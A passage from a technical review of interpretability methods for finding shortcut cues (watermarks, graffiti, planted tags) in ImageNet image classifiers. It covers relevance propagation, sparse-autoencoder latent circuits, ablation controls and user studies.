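DRSA, applied to "carton" in VGG-16 with four subspaces, put the Chinese watermark characters largely into one subspace. That subspace's share of the relevance separated watermarked from unwatermarked photographs with an AUC of 0.909. The best of SpRAy's four heatmap clusters reached an AUC of 0.842.

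The study then tested whether removing this share would correct the network's mistakes. It used the validation photographs of cartons and of four classes that VGG-16 tends to confuse with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Pasting Chinese watermarks onto a quarter of the non-carton photographs lowered accuracy from about 82 to 76 percent. The correction, which resembles SpuFix, subtracts from the "carton" score any amount by which the subspace's share exceeds its average for training photographs of cartons. This regained 3.6 percentage points, more than the same correction did with any of the other three subspaces. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images regained 4.8 points.

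This is stronger evidence than the mannequin-head result, because the watermarks were in the pixels and the method had to find its own direction. But the experiment is small. Five classes have only 250 validation photographs, so 3.6 points would be nine photographs, and the advantage of retraining would be three. The chosen subspace also still contained contributions unrelated to the watermark, many of them negative, which is why the correction subtracts only the part above the average.

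The search used no concept photographs, but the researchers knew about the carton watermark before they looked at the four subspaces. The experiment therefore shows that the method can isolate the watermark's characters, but not whether someone unaware of the watermark would have recognised the subspace as a shortcut.

### Single filters

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, look for concepts in the individual filters of a convolutional network. Their method runs the backward pass of LRP through one filter and blocks the others at that layer. This produces a heatmap for that filter alone, which sums to the filter's contribution to the class score.

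Researchers usually find out what a filter responds to by looking at the photographs that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the photographs in which it contributes most to a given class. A filter can be very active in a photograph without affecting the prediction. The same filter can also contribute to different classes in different ways, so each class gets its own set of examples.

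In one photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap mostly highlights the head. The filter heatmaps separate a red spot and a black eye on the head from the dots on the body. Summing each heatmap shows that the dots contributed most. The names "red spot" and "dots" are the researchers' interpretation of the example photographs.

They also used the method to investigate a shortcut. They identified the filters involved, then switched off the most relevant ones to see how much recognition of the correct class depended on them. They also started from a filter and searched for other classes that use it. Switching off filters is an ablation, so it gives evidence about whether the model uses the shortcut, which a heatmap cannot give.

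An ablation shows that the filter matters, but the filter may respond to more than the watermark. If it responds to thin dark strokes in general, switching it off may lower the score even in photographs with no writing. To separate the two, a researcher can run the ablation on the same photograph with and without the watermark:

watermark's effect through the filter = (drop in score with the watermark) − (drop in score without it).

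Suppose switching off the filter lowers the "carton" score by 3 points in the watermarked version of the image and by 2.5 in the clean one. Only the difference, half a point, is due to the watermark. If the watermark adds 8 points to the score in the intact network, most of its effect must come through other filters, and a method that identified this one as "the watermark filter" would be wrong.

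## Sparse autoencoders and circuits: can one component be named as the shortcut?

A latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may isolate a shortcut better than a filter that responds to thin dark strokes of every kind. If one latent responded only to graffiti, a researcher could ablate it (switch it off) and check whether the network still labelled painted walls "freight car". One study has done this for seven ImageNet classes with documented shortcuts, and on average the ablations worked well. But the study has few controls, and other research on SAEs gives reasons to doubt that a single latent is stable enough to be named as the shortcut.

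### How a TopK SAE rewrites the activations

Let x be the vector that a vision transformer holds for one patch, or for the class token, at a given layer. A TopK SAE turns it into a list of latent activations, z, and then back into an approximation of the original, x̂:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training sets the two matrices and the offset b. W_enc gives each latent a raw activation, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. For example, if there are four latents and k = 2, raw activations of 5, 1, 3 and 0.5 become z = (5, 0, 3, 0). The approximation is 5 times the first direction plus 3 times the third, plus b.

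Training mainly aims to minimize ‖x − x̂‖². The SAE gets no labels showing which photographs contain graffiti, but if graffiti changes the activations in a consistent way, giving it a latent of its own may be an efficient way to reduce the error. The SAE could also split graffiti among several latents or combine it with brick walls. Some latents are never among the k largest and so stop learning. A second term in the loss trains these on the leftover error, x − x̂, to bring them back into use.

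Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained TopK SAEs on the layers of a ViT-B/16 classifier, CLIP and DINOv2. (They are a different group from the one that introduced TCAV.) They used ImageNet's training photographs and chose SAEs for which

‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖² < 0.15.

By this measure, the latents leave out up to 15 percent of the activations, which could include part of a shortcut.

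The team and 16 non-specialists rated how interpretable the latents and the network's own neurons were. Both groups found the latents clearly easier to interpret at every layer. Ratings were lower in the middle layers, where a latent might represent something like the gap between two objects. The appendix to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* includes example latents for hands and watermarks. These examples show that the networks encode hands and watermarks, but not whether any class score depends on them.

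Ablation can show whether a model's prediction depends on a particular latent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025) reports the effect of suppressing a latent for blue feathers in a vision transformer given an image of a blue jay. The prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Blue feathers are a core feature of blue jays, but the same edit can test a latent for a shortcut.

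### Linking latents into a circuit

A circuit also needs links between latents. To measure one exactly, a researcher would set a latent u to a neutral value, let the change reach the class score only through a latent d in the next layer, and record the result. With thousands of latents in every layer, there are far too many pairs to do this for each. *Attribution patching* estimates the result from gradients:

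importance of the link u → d = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′).

Here u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset, and m is the score of the chosen class minus the average score of all classes. In an invented example, a graffiti latent has an activation of 4 in one photograph and a median of 0. Each unit of its activation raises a "freight car" latent by 0.5, and each unit of the "freight car" latent raises m by 2. The link therefore contributes 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4 points to m.

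Because m subtracts the average score, a latent that raises all 1,000 scores equally gets no credit. But a latent can get credit for raising the "freight car" score even if it raises a close rival's score just as much.

Kim and colleagues build the circuit backwards, starting with the k latents in the last layer that matter most for the class. They then take the k latents in the previous layer with the strongest total links to those already chosen, and repeat this down to the first layer. A "top-3" circuit has three latents per layer. To keep the computation to a few seconds per photograph, they average each latent over all patches and skip the attention steps. The circuit can therefore show that graffiti feeds into "freight car", but not how the information gets from the painted patches to the class token.

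Like any method based on gradients, attribution patching can miss a latent whose effect has levelled off. Gradients in vision transformers are also noisy, and the team had to correct them with a technique called LibraGrad. They checked the circuits mainly by *faithfulness*:

faithfulness = (m with the circuit only − m with nothing) / (m with the whole network − m with nothing).

On 1,500 random validation photographs, the ViT's latent circuits averaged 94.1 percent faithfulness, compared with 30.2 percent for randomly chosen latents and 61.4 percent for circuits of neurons. These averages cover circuit sizes from no latents to all of them, so they do not show how faithful a circuit with three latents per layer is.

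The evidence for individual links is weaker. When the team ablated the circuit's latents in one layer, the circuit's later latents fell by an average of 54.5 percent, compared with 35.6 percent in random circuits. A claim that one latent feeds another depends more on this comparison than on faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns only the final score.

### Seven classes, one photograph each

For their shortcut test, Kim and colleagues used seven classes from Neuhaus and colleagues. For each class, they chose one photograph that contained the known cue, built its top-3 circuit in the ViT, and looked for a latent that matched the cue. They found one for every class, always in layer 9, the next-to-last layer of the circuit.

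| Class | Latent in layer 9 | Name the researchers gave it |
|---|---|---|
| hummingbird | 1210 | bird feeder |
| freight car | 2371 | graffiti |
| koala | 1369 | eucalyptus |
| fireboat | 1648 | water jet |
| hard disc | 2867 | label |
| gondola | 307 | house/river |
| racket | 855 | tennis court/player |

In the "freight car" circuit, latents for graffiti, containers and wheels feed into a final latent for freight cars. Containers and wheels are reasonable evidence of a freight car, so the graffiti latent was the obvious one to remove.

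The team then ablated the seven latents and measured accuracy on ImageNet and mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet. The AUC measures how well the class probability separates real examples of the class from photographs of the cue alone. They compared the ablation with SpuFix, which subtracts the cue's contribution from the class score.

| | Accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 0.849 | 0.854 |
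| One latent ablated per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

The ablations achieved

(0.904 − 0.854) / (0.917 − 0.854) = 0.050 / 0.063,

or about 79 percent of SpuFix's gain. (Since the published figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 78 to 81 percent.) In other terms, the original network ranks a photograph of the cue above a real example in 14.6 percent of comparisons, and the edited one in 9.6 percent.

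This is impressive because SpuFix uses all the training photographs of a class, while the researchers found each latent using a single photograph. It also shows that the latents matter in other photographs.

SpuFix uses only one matched direction per class and may miss part of the shortcut, so Kim and colleagues go too far in calling it an upper bound. The 79 percent is a share of what SpuFix achieved, so it doesn't measure how much of the network's reliance on the cues the seven latents account for.

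The seven classes are also probably unusually strong cases. Mean AUC rose by 0.063 over these seven, but by only 0.008 over 100 classes when Neuhaus and colleagues applied SpuFix to a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The networks may differ, but an ablation would probably have much less to correct for most shortcuts on the longer list.

### What could produce the same gain

A higher AUC is better evidence than a lower class score. If a latent represented the freight car itself, ablating it would lower the probability of "freight car" mainly in photographs of real freight cars, and the AUC would fall. The AUC rises only if ablation lowers the class probability more when only the cue is present. So on average the chosen latents affect how the network classifies photographs of the cue.

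It is less clear that the latents represent the cues the researchers named. The photographs of bird feeders also show gardens, so ablating a latent for out-of-focus leaves might raise the AUC too. Kim and colleagues did not ablate other latents for comparison. A randomly chosen latent would be a weak control, because most latents are inactive in any given photograph and ablating them would change nothing. A better control would be another latent that is just as active in the feeder photographs. If ablating it raised the AUC by a similar amount, the result would depend on what feeder photographs have in common, and "bird feeder" would be too specific a name.

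The names "house/river" and "tennis court/player" each cover two things, and a person who knows that the answer is "houses along a canal" will probably accept a latent that responds to either one. If latent 855 responds only to the lines of a tennis court, a method that reports players would be wrong, but the AUC can't show this. Checking would require editing the court and the player separately.

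Only averages are available, so the gain could come from a single class. A mean gain of 0.050 over seven classes adds up to 0.35, which is the same as one class rising from 0.55 to 0.90 while the others stay the same. The small loss of accuracy could also hide a much larger loss in these classes. If it was measured on all 50,000 validation photographs, a fall of 0.001 is about 50 photographs. All 50 could belong to the seven classes, which have only 350 photographs in total, so accuracy on those classes could have dropped by as much as 14 points. Ablating a latent also changes the input to every class. Removing the water jet might harm "fountain", for which it is close to a core feature, whereas SpuFix changes only the score it is meant to correct.

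### Seven hits and no correct rejections

Seven successes in seven attempts is a small sample. A method that found the cue in only 65 percent of classes would still succeed all seven times about 5 percent of the time. Each circuit also came from a single photograph, which the researchers chose because it contained the cue. Nobody has reported how often the graffiti latent appears in circuits for other photographs of painted freight cars.

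The people interpreting the circuits also knew which shortcut they were looking for. This helped them less than it might have, because all seven latents come from the same layer, where a top-3 circuit has only three candidates. But checking whether one of three latents looks like graffiti is still much easier than working out whether any of them is a shortcut, and if so, which. The list of classes also favors the method, because Neuhaus and colleagues compiled it by searching for directions in activation space, and latents are also directions in that space.

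The study's biggest gap is that it has no false-alarm rate. A top-3 circuit always contains three latents per layer, whether or not the class has a shortcut, and a person asked to find something suspicious will often find it. The other circuits in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* show how false alarms could happen. The ViT circuit for "Granny Smith" contains latents for green, for round shapes and for the apple itself, so it seems correct to find no shortcut there. But the CLIP circuits for a tennis ball, a wall clock and an oscilloscope all have latents for the background in their early layers, and one of these, latent 236 in layer 1, appears in both the clock and oscilloscope circuits.

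These background latents could be shortcuts, or they could be a harmless first step in separating an object from a plain wall. The researchers describe them without calling them spurious, and no experiment has tested them. If a reader would have called the same kind of latent a shortcut in a class known to have one, the seven hits are weaker evidence. To find out, researchers could build circuits for classes in which pasting or removing a cue has no measurable effect, and count how often people still call that cue a shortcut.

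### One latent or many?

Two other methods remove a whole group of latents. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) starts from photographs that people have already sorted by whether they contain the cue. At each layer, it selects every latent j for which

average activation with the cue > average activation without it + τ,

and sets all of them to zero, one layer at a time. The researchers tried values of the threshold τ from 0.000001 to 1 and balanced the gain for the worst-performing group of photographs against the loss for the others.

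This method selects latents by what they encode, while circuit analysis selects them by their estimated effect on the score. With a low threshold, the group may include many latents that differ between the two sets of photographs but don't influence the answer. Setting these to zero does little harm, but reporting the whole group as parts of the shortcut would be a mistake.

Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, work on the final vector that CLIP computes for an image. They use CLIP itself to sort the photographs with a phrase for the cue, such as "a photo of a male", and score each latent by

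(average activation with the cue − average activation without it) × (cosine between the latent's direction and the phrase's vector).

They keep the highest-scoring latents and find the subspace these span. They then subtract part of the component in that subspace, but only for images that lie unusually far from the others in their predicted class or whose nearest neighbours have different predictions. In one test on a dataset of celebrity faces, the task is to tell blonde from dark hair, and the cue is the person's sex. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and sex rose from 73.4 to 85.2 percent in CLIP ViT-L/14 and from 78.9 to 83.5 percent in the smaller ViT-B/32.

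Results on faces do not carry over directly to ImageNet, but they suggest that a cue as broad as a person's sex involves many latents, while a compact one such as graffiti may need fewer. Even for graffiti, the remaining gap to SpuFix could mean that one latent does not encode the whole cue. A researcher who insists on naming a single component may therefore identify only part of a shortcut that is spread across several.

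### Would another SAE contain the same latent?

"Latent 2371 in layer 9" refers to an entry in the dictionary of one SAE. A second SAE trained on the same activations from a different random initialization will learn a somewhat different dictionary. Researchers usually compare two dictionaries by pairing the latents whose directions are most alike, but two latents can have the same direction and be active on different patches.

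Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared what the paired latents do. He ablated a latent from one SAE and recorded how the network's output changed, then ablated its partner from the other SAE and recorded that change. A pair passes if

(size of the difference between the two changes)² / (size of the first change)² ≤ 0.25,

with the squared sizes summed over a set of images. In other words, the difference can be at most half as large as the first change. He trained five SAEs for each of three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, a network trained on images and captions. Between 12 and 70 percent of the pairs passed, depending on the combination. None passed when the second SAE had random directions that training could not alter, and none passed when he shuffled the partners among trained latents.

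A variant of the measure shows why similar directions are not enough. At the layer where the ablation happens, the same ratio is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations across patches, and r is the strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first. Take two latents that are equally strong (r = 1) and point almost the same way (c = 0.98), but overlap only partly in where they are active (ρ = 0.6). The ratio is 2 − 1.176, or about 0.82, far above the limit. Someone comparing only their directions would have called them the same latent.

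So the graffiti latent might have no good counterpart in a second SAE. It might also have a very good one, because Li used a different kind of SAE from Kim and colleagues and trained it on only 4,000 photographs rather than the ImageNet training set. Neither study tested the other's SAEs.

A known-answer test requires only that someone who repeats the whole procedure with a new SAE again finds a latent that responds to graffiti and has a similar effect when ablated, even if latent 2371 itself doesn't exist in every SAE. If the new SAE splits graffiti between two latents, the method can still succeed by reporting both. Repeating the seven-class test with five SAEs would show whether the method succeeds across SAEs, and would take about five times as much compute as the original test.

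### Latents that match the cue and never respond

Even if a latent's direction has a cosine near 1 with the watermark's concept activation vector, the latent may not be active when the watermark is present. Bal (2026), *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, demonstrates this problem in a small artificial model that squeezes 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. In each of the two SAEs that Bal audited, all 22 features had a matching latent with a cosine of at least 0.90. But 17 of the 22 matching latents in a deliberately poor SAE, and 2 of the 22 in a well-trained one, were never active when the feature was present. Ablating such a latent does nothing, because there is no activation to remove.

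This happens partly because the matching ignores signs. A model with fewer dimensions than features may represent two features that rarely occur together as opposite directions, d and −d. A single latent with direction d matches both perfectly but is active for only one. If the other is the watermark, the latent never responds to it, although adding or subtracting the latent's direction would still change how strongly the model represents a watermark. Bal found that good training does not remove this problem. A second cause, mainly in the poor SAE, is that other latents are repeatedly more active than the matching one, so TopK sets it to zero.

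The percentages apply to a toy model and may be quite different for a vision transformer. In a small check on the language model GPT-2, 7 of 83 concepts had a matching latent, and 1 of those 7 was inert.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the seven-class test. Kim and colleagues chose latents that were active in a photograph with the cue and had strong estimated effects, rather than latents similar to a known direction. The change in AUC also confirms that at least some of the ablations had an effect. The objection would apply to a study that trained a probe for Chinese characters, looked up the nearest latent, and did no further tests.

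### SAEs for different networks

An SAE method that succeeds on one network may fail on another for reasons that have little to do with the SAE. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng (2026) trained 60 SAEs on ImageNet activations from five ViT-B networks that had been trained in different ways, and scored the SAEs on seven measures. The choice of network explained more than 60 percent of the variation on five of the measures and more than 90 percent on three. Settings such as dictionary size mattered more than the network only for reconstruction error.

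For the network trained by filling in hidden patches (MAE), SAE latents had no more spatial structure than chance would produce, while those for the other four networks were strongly structured. A researcher would probably have trouble recognising a watermark latent in such a network by looking at which patches activate it. The ImageNet-W experiments also included a much larger MAE network, which still had a Carton Gap of +30 after further training on ImageNet's labels. An SAE might do badly on that network even though the shortcut is well documented, but nobody has checked whether training on labels restores the spatial structure.

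The networks trained to predict ImageNet's labels, where the evidence of shortcuts is best, may also be among the harder ones to describe with latents. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports the fraction of variance that SAEs leave unexplained on ImageNet's validation photographs, with about 30 latents active per patch:

| Network (Base size) | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | 0.030 |
| DINOv2 | 0.039 |
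| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 0.099 |
| DeiT3 | 0.215 |

DeiT3, the network trained on class labels, generally has the largest share of unexplained variance, though the large CLIP network's share is slightly larger than the large DeiT3's. Low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee a useful SAE. Gohil and colleagues found that, across networks, it was a poor indicator of how well the reconstructed activations preserved performance on other tasks. But when a fifth of the variance is missing from the latents, failure to find a shortcut among them is weak evidence that the network has none.

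### Is an SAE the right tool for a known cue?

More generally, SAEs are arguably better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. A researcher who already suspects the watermark can get a direction for it immediately by pasting it onto photographs. An SAE trained without that information may have no watermark latent, or several, and either way it leaves out part of the activations. But when nobody knows what the cue is, researchers can't paste it onto photographs, which is the main alternative to using an SAE.

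Evidence from language models gives this some support. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) includes a test of removing spurious correlations. It starts with a classifier that has learned to predict a person's profession partly from their gender, selects the latents with the most influence on a separate probe for gender, ablates them, and measures whether the profession classifier improves. This resembles ablating the graffiti latent. However, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the test's score is a poor guide to SAE quality. The score fell as SAEs trained for longer when 500 latents were ablated, and it still fell for two of the four SAEs he followed when only ten were ablated, which is the usual setting. On artificial data with known features, the score fell as true quality rose when many latents were ablated.

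The rise in AUC in the seven-class test shows that the edit worked on this network. A larger rise from another SAE would not by itself show that its latents correspond better to what the network represents. Chanin also measured how much the score changes when the test is rerun on the same SAE with different random choices. At ten latents, where the average score is only 0.174, two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to stand out from this variation. No comparable figure exists for the mean AUC after ablating one latent per class.

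On faces, by contrast, the SAE edit by Yalavarthi and colleagues did slightly better than TIE, a method that uses no SAE and shifts CLIP's image vectors along a direction computed from a text description of the cue. On the worst-performing group, the SAE edit reached 85.2 percent accuracy and TIE 84.6 percent in ViT-L/14, and the difference was similar in ViT-B/32. So an SAE can at least match a direct method on a known cue.

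Even if the argument is right, tests on known shortcuts still have a use. Researchers can't score an SAE on shortcuts that nobody has identified, so they have to use known ones and not tell whoever reads the latents what the shortcut is.

### A stronger test

The carton watermark would be a good first test case. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* already mentions latents for watermarks, and researchers can add the characters to any photograph. But a brief search found no study that tests an SAE on the class "carton" or on Li and colleagues' ImageNet-W.

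Such a study could ablate the named latent while the network classifies photographs with and without the watermark, as described for single filters, and express the result as a share of the watermark's total effect. If the watermark adds 8 points to the "carton" score in the intact network and 2 points after the ablation, the latent accounts for 75 percent of the effect. The researcher would report this share for every class and every SAE, next to the share for another latent that is equally active on the characters. If several latents contribute to the effect, ablating them together gives their joint share, and the number of latents needed to reach, say, 90 percent would show whether one component can be named as the shortcut.

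The frozen ResNet-50 with two different last layers would make a good second part. An SAE trained on its final activations would have the same latents for both versions, so a sound method should find differences only in the links from latents to classes. It should find a stronger link from the watermark latent to "carton" in the version that relies more on the watermark.

Measuring the false alarm rate takes the most work. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 5 percent, a study would need about 60 control classes with no false alarms, all of them classes where someone has already shown that adding the cue does not change the class score. This is feasible for watermarks, because running the model once on a few thousand photographs with the watermark pasted in gives all 1,000 class scores. For feeders and eucalyptus leaves, someone would have to edit each photograph individually.

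## Finding a shortcut without being told what it is

In most of the tests so far, the researcher already knows which shortcut to look for. Someone who suspects watermarks can train a probe for them, and someone looking for graffiti only has to choose among three latents. A person auditing a new classifier usually has no such hint, and the evidence that interpretability methods help there is mixed. They mostly failed in one careful experiment with planted shortcuts, but researchers have used them on ImageNet to find shortcuts that nobody had described.

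### Confirmation and discovery

Confirming a suspected shortcut means answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a network uses Chinese characters to recognise cartons. If the answer is yes in half of the test cases, guessing is right half the time. Discovering a shortcut is an open-ended task because the method has to identify what the network uses that is not part of the object. A lucky guess is unlikely here, but a method can still include the right cue simply by producing a long list. A useful measure is therefore how many candidates a person has to inspect to find the cue. With 32 candidates in random order, the average is 16.5.

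A documented shortcut can stand in for an unknown one if the analyst isn't told what it is until the end. An organiser would choose some classes where an intervention has shown that the network relies on a cue, and others where adding the cue does not change the network's output. The analyst would receive the networks without knowing which classes have a shortcut, and return a ranked list of suspected cues for each class. The organiser would write down in advance which answers count as correct.

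If the analyst reports a cue that no catalogue lists, the organiser should add it to or remove it from some photographs and check whether the class score changes before calling the report a false alarm.

### Three planted cues

Adebayo and colleagues came close to this design, though not on ImageNet-1k. They trained networks on three tasks: estimating the stage of bone development from hand X-rays (12,282 training images), grading arthritis from knee X-rays (5,778 training images), and telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task, they added a cue to images in a single class. The cue was a small text tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag read "MGH", like a hospital's label, and was added to images in the class "pre-puberty".

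Each comparison involves a "spurious" network, which relies heavily on the planted cue, and a "normal" one, which hardly responds to it. (The team sorted them by the spurious score.) Write E(network, image) for a heatmap and sim for the similarity of two pictures. The three measures are

known-signal detection = sim( E(spurious network, image with cue), the cue's region )

cause for concern = sim( E(spurious network, image without cue), E(normal network, image without cue) )

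false alarm = sim( E(normal network, image with cue), E(spurious network, image with cue) ).

The first measure should be high, because someone who knows about the cue should see it highlighted. The second applies when an auditor has only images without the cue. If it is high, the faulty network's heatmaps look normal and the auditor gets no warning. The third is high if the normal network's heatmaps look as suspicious as the faulty network's. A variant compares the normal network's heatmap directly with the cue's region.

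For sim, the team used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag on dog photographs:

| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
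| Cause for concern | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| False alarm, compared with the cue's region | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

(Guided backpropagation is a version of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network.)

The first row no longer looks like success when compared with the last. With the input gradient, heatmaps from the network that ignores the tag match the tag's region slightly better than those from the network that depends on it. With the other three methods, the network that depends on the tag has the better match, but by at most 0.07. On the X-rays, the network that depends on the shortcut always has the better match, by 0.01 to 0.21. This agrees with the results for the watermarked cats and dogs.

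The absolute SSIM values are harder to interpret. The team bases its chance level on pairs of unrelated natural images, which have an SSIM below 0.005. But a picture of the tag's region is blank almost everywhere, and so are many heatmaps, so the two may score well merely because their blank parts match. Heatmaps that don't highlight the tag would give a better chance level.

All four methods failed to reveal the blur. Known-signal detection ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks, so even a person who knew about the blur would have had trouble seeing it in the maps.

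Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern row that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag. The numbers alone don't quite establish this. By the team's own scale, 0.39 to 0.42 is at most a weak-to-moderate similarity, so the two networks' heatmaps do differ on ordinary images. But heatmaps for two normal networks with different random starting points might differ as much, and without that figure we can't tell whether the difference is a warning sign. The conclusion is still plausible, because the heatmap of an image without the tag has no tag to highlight, and an auditor rarely has a normal version of the network for comparison.

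### Concept scores and influential training images

The same study tested TCAV, the method based on concept vectors, on the hand X-rays. The ordinary concepts were six parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the researchers added the tag or the stripes as a concept, a statistical test detected the network's reliance on it. Without that concept, the test found no significant difference between the two networks' scores for the six body parts.

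TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, because it did not indicate that the normal networks relied on the cues. It had trouble detecting the blur even when the blur was one of the concepts tested.

A program such as ACE can propose concepts so that people don't have to choose them. ACE cuts images into segments, treats groups of similar segments as concepts, and can score only the concepts it finds this way. But it isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25 percent of the images the team examined, and it was ineffective at isolating the stripes and the blur.

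Influence functions work differently. They rank the training images by how much each affected the network's loss on one test image:

influence of training image i on test image t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Roughly, two images have a strong connection if learning from one would change the weights in a way that matters for the other. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation and can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate each network and used it to compute the influences. The correlation between the linear model's outputs and the network's was 0.87.

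When the test image contained a planted cue, the training images ranked most influential for the spurious network contained that cue more often than those ranked most influential for the normal one. This held for all three cues, including the blur. But the user has to pick a test image that contains the cue and then notice what the top-ranked images have in common. A standard score for such rankings, the share of top-ranked images from the test image's class, can make the spurious network look better than the normal one. If all the tagged training images belong to one class, a network that groups images by their tags will also group them by class.

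### Two hundred people

To find out whether explanations help people, the team recruited 200 participants. Of these, 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the field. They saw a classifier of dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). A randomly chosen group learned in advance that the classifier might rely on spurious signals, and the others did not. Participants saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. These are the median ratings:

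| Explanation | Not told, normal network | Not told, spurious network | Told, normal network | Told, spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who had not been told about the shortcut, and that only TCAV was effective for those who had. This is right if "effective" means that people rejected the faulty network, since the median of 2 with TCAV among those who had been told is the only one below the middle of the scale. But explanations did make some difference to people who had not been told. Their median rating for the spurious network was 3 with every kind of explanation and 4 without any, and the study marks all three results as statistically significant.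 The normal network's median stayed at 4 with heatmaps and TCAV scores, so these explanations seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful of the spurious network specifically. The influential training images lowered both networks' ratings equally, so they did not help people tell the two apart.

The participants were also rating a product. Someone can distrust a classifier without knowing that it relies on tags, so the medians don't show how many people identified the cue. Participants who succeeded with TCAV after being told about the cue were also confirming it rather than discovering it.

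### How spectral relevance analysis searches a dataset

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) needs no list of concepts. It is the automatic comparison of heatmaps that revealed the aeroplane padding, and Anders and colleagues extended it to ImageNet. It takes one class at a time:

1. Compute a heatmap for each of the class's training images, about 1,300 in ImageNet, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
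2. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
3. Use the links to place similar heatmaps close together, and divide them into clusters.
4. Score how well separated the clusters are, and rank the classes by this score.
5. Look at the photographs and heatmaps in the clusters that stand apart.

"Spectral" refers to the third step. Let Wᵢⱼ be 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 if they are not. The method looks for a coordinate yᵢ for each heatmap that makes

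sum over all pairs of Wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)²

as small as possible, with a condition that stops all the coordinates from being equal. Suppose 100 photographs have a watermark in the same corner and their heatmaps link only to each other. The method can then give those 100 heatmaps one value and all the others a second value. No link joins the two groups, so the sum is zero and the watermarked group stands apart.

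The separability score follows an idea of the statistician Ronald Fisher. Along the direction that separates the clusters best, it compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them:

separability = variation between clusters / variation within clusters.

Clusters that are tight and far apart give a high score, and clusters that run into each other give a low one.

A high score means that the network's heatmaps for a class fall into distinct groups. This could be because some of the photographs have a watermark, or because some cars face the camera and others stand side-on. A person still has to look to find out which, but the ranking helps them choose where to start among 1,000 classes.

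SpRAy can also miss a cue that occurs in every image of a class, because it compares heatmaps within the class and such a cue creates no separate cluster. Adebayo and colleagues describe pasting the hospital tag onto all the pre-puberty X-rays. SpRAy might well find a single cluster in those images, even though the network depends almost entirely on the tag. Searches for directions along which activations vary have the same weakness. Natural shortcuts are easier to find in this respect, since feeders, for example, appear in only some photographs of hummingbirds.

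### What the search found on ImageNet

Anders and colleagues checked the ranking against their own labels for the 20 classes with the highest separability, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. The AUC was high for the top 20 and essentially random for the rest. The ranking can therefore help an auditor decide which classes to inspect first, but not which ones to skip.

Experts made the labels by looking at images and heatmaps, so even a good AUC shows only that the algorithm's output matches what those experts saw, not that the network relies on the cue.

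The search found cues worth testing, including the watermark on cartons, the mannequins that appear with stoles, and a suspicious group of photographs in the class "laptop". For "swimming trunks", the cluster containing the cue ranked third out of 32. A random order would put it in the top three about 9 percent of the time, so the ranking was better than most random orders. An auditor working down the list would still have had to open three clusters to find the cue.

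Of the four marks that the team pasted onto other photographs, only the central carton watermark had a clear effect. One in four is not a reliable estimate of precision, because the experiments could have missed real effects, but the result shows why a cluster should be treated as only a suspected shortcut until somebody has tested it.

Such pipelines can also cover too little of the dataset. Neuhaus and colleagues object that an earlier one, though it ran on ImageNet, led to an analysis of only a few spurious features in 100 classes. Their own search through activation directions covered the whole dataset. Like Singla and Feizi's catalogue, it counts as discovery because the people who judged the candidates had no list of expected cues.

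### Shortening the list with a sparse last layer

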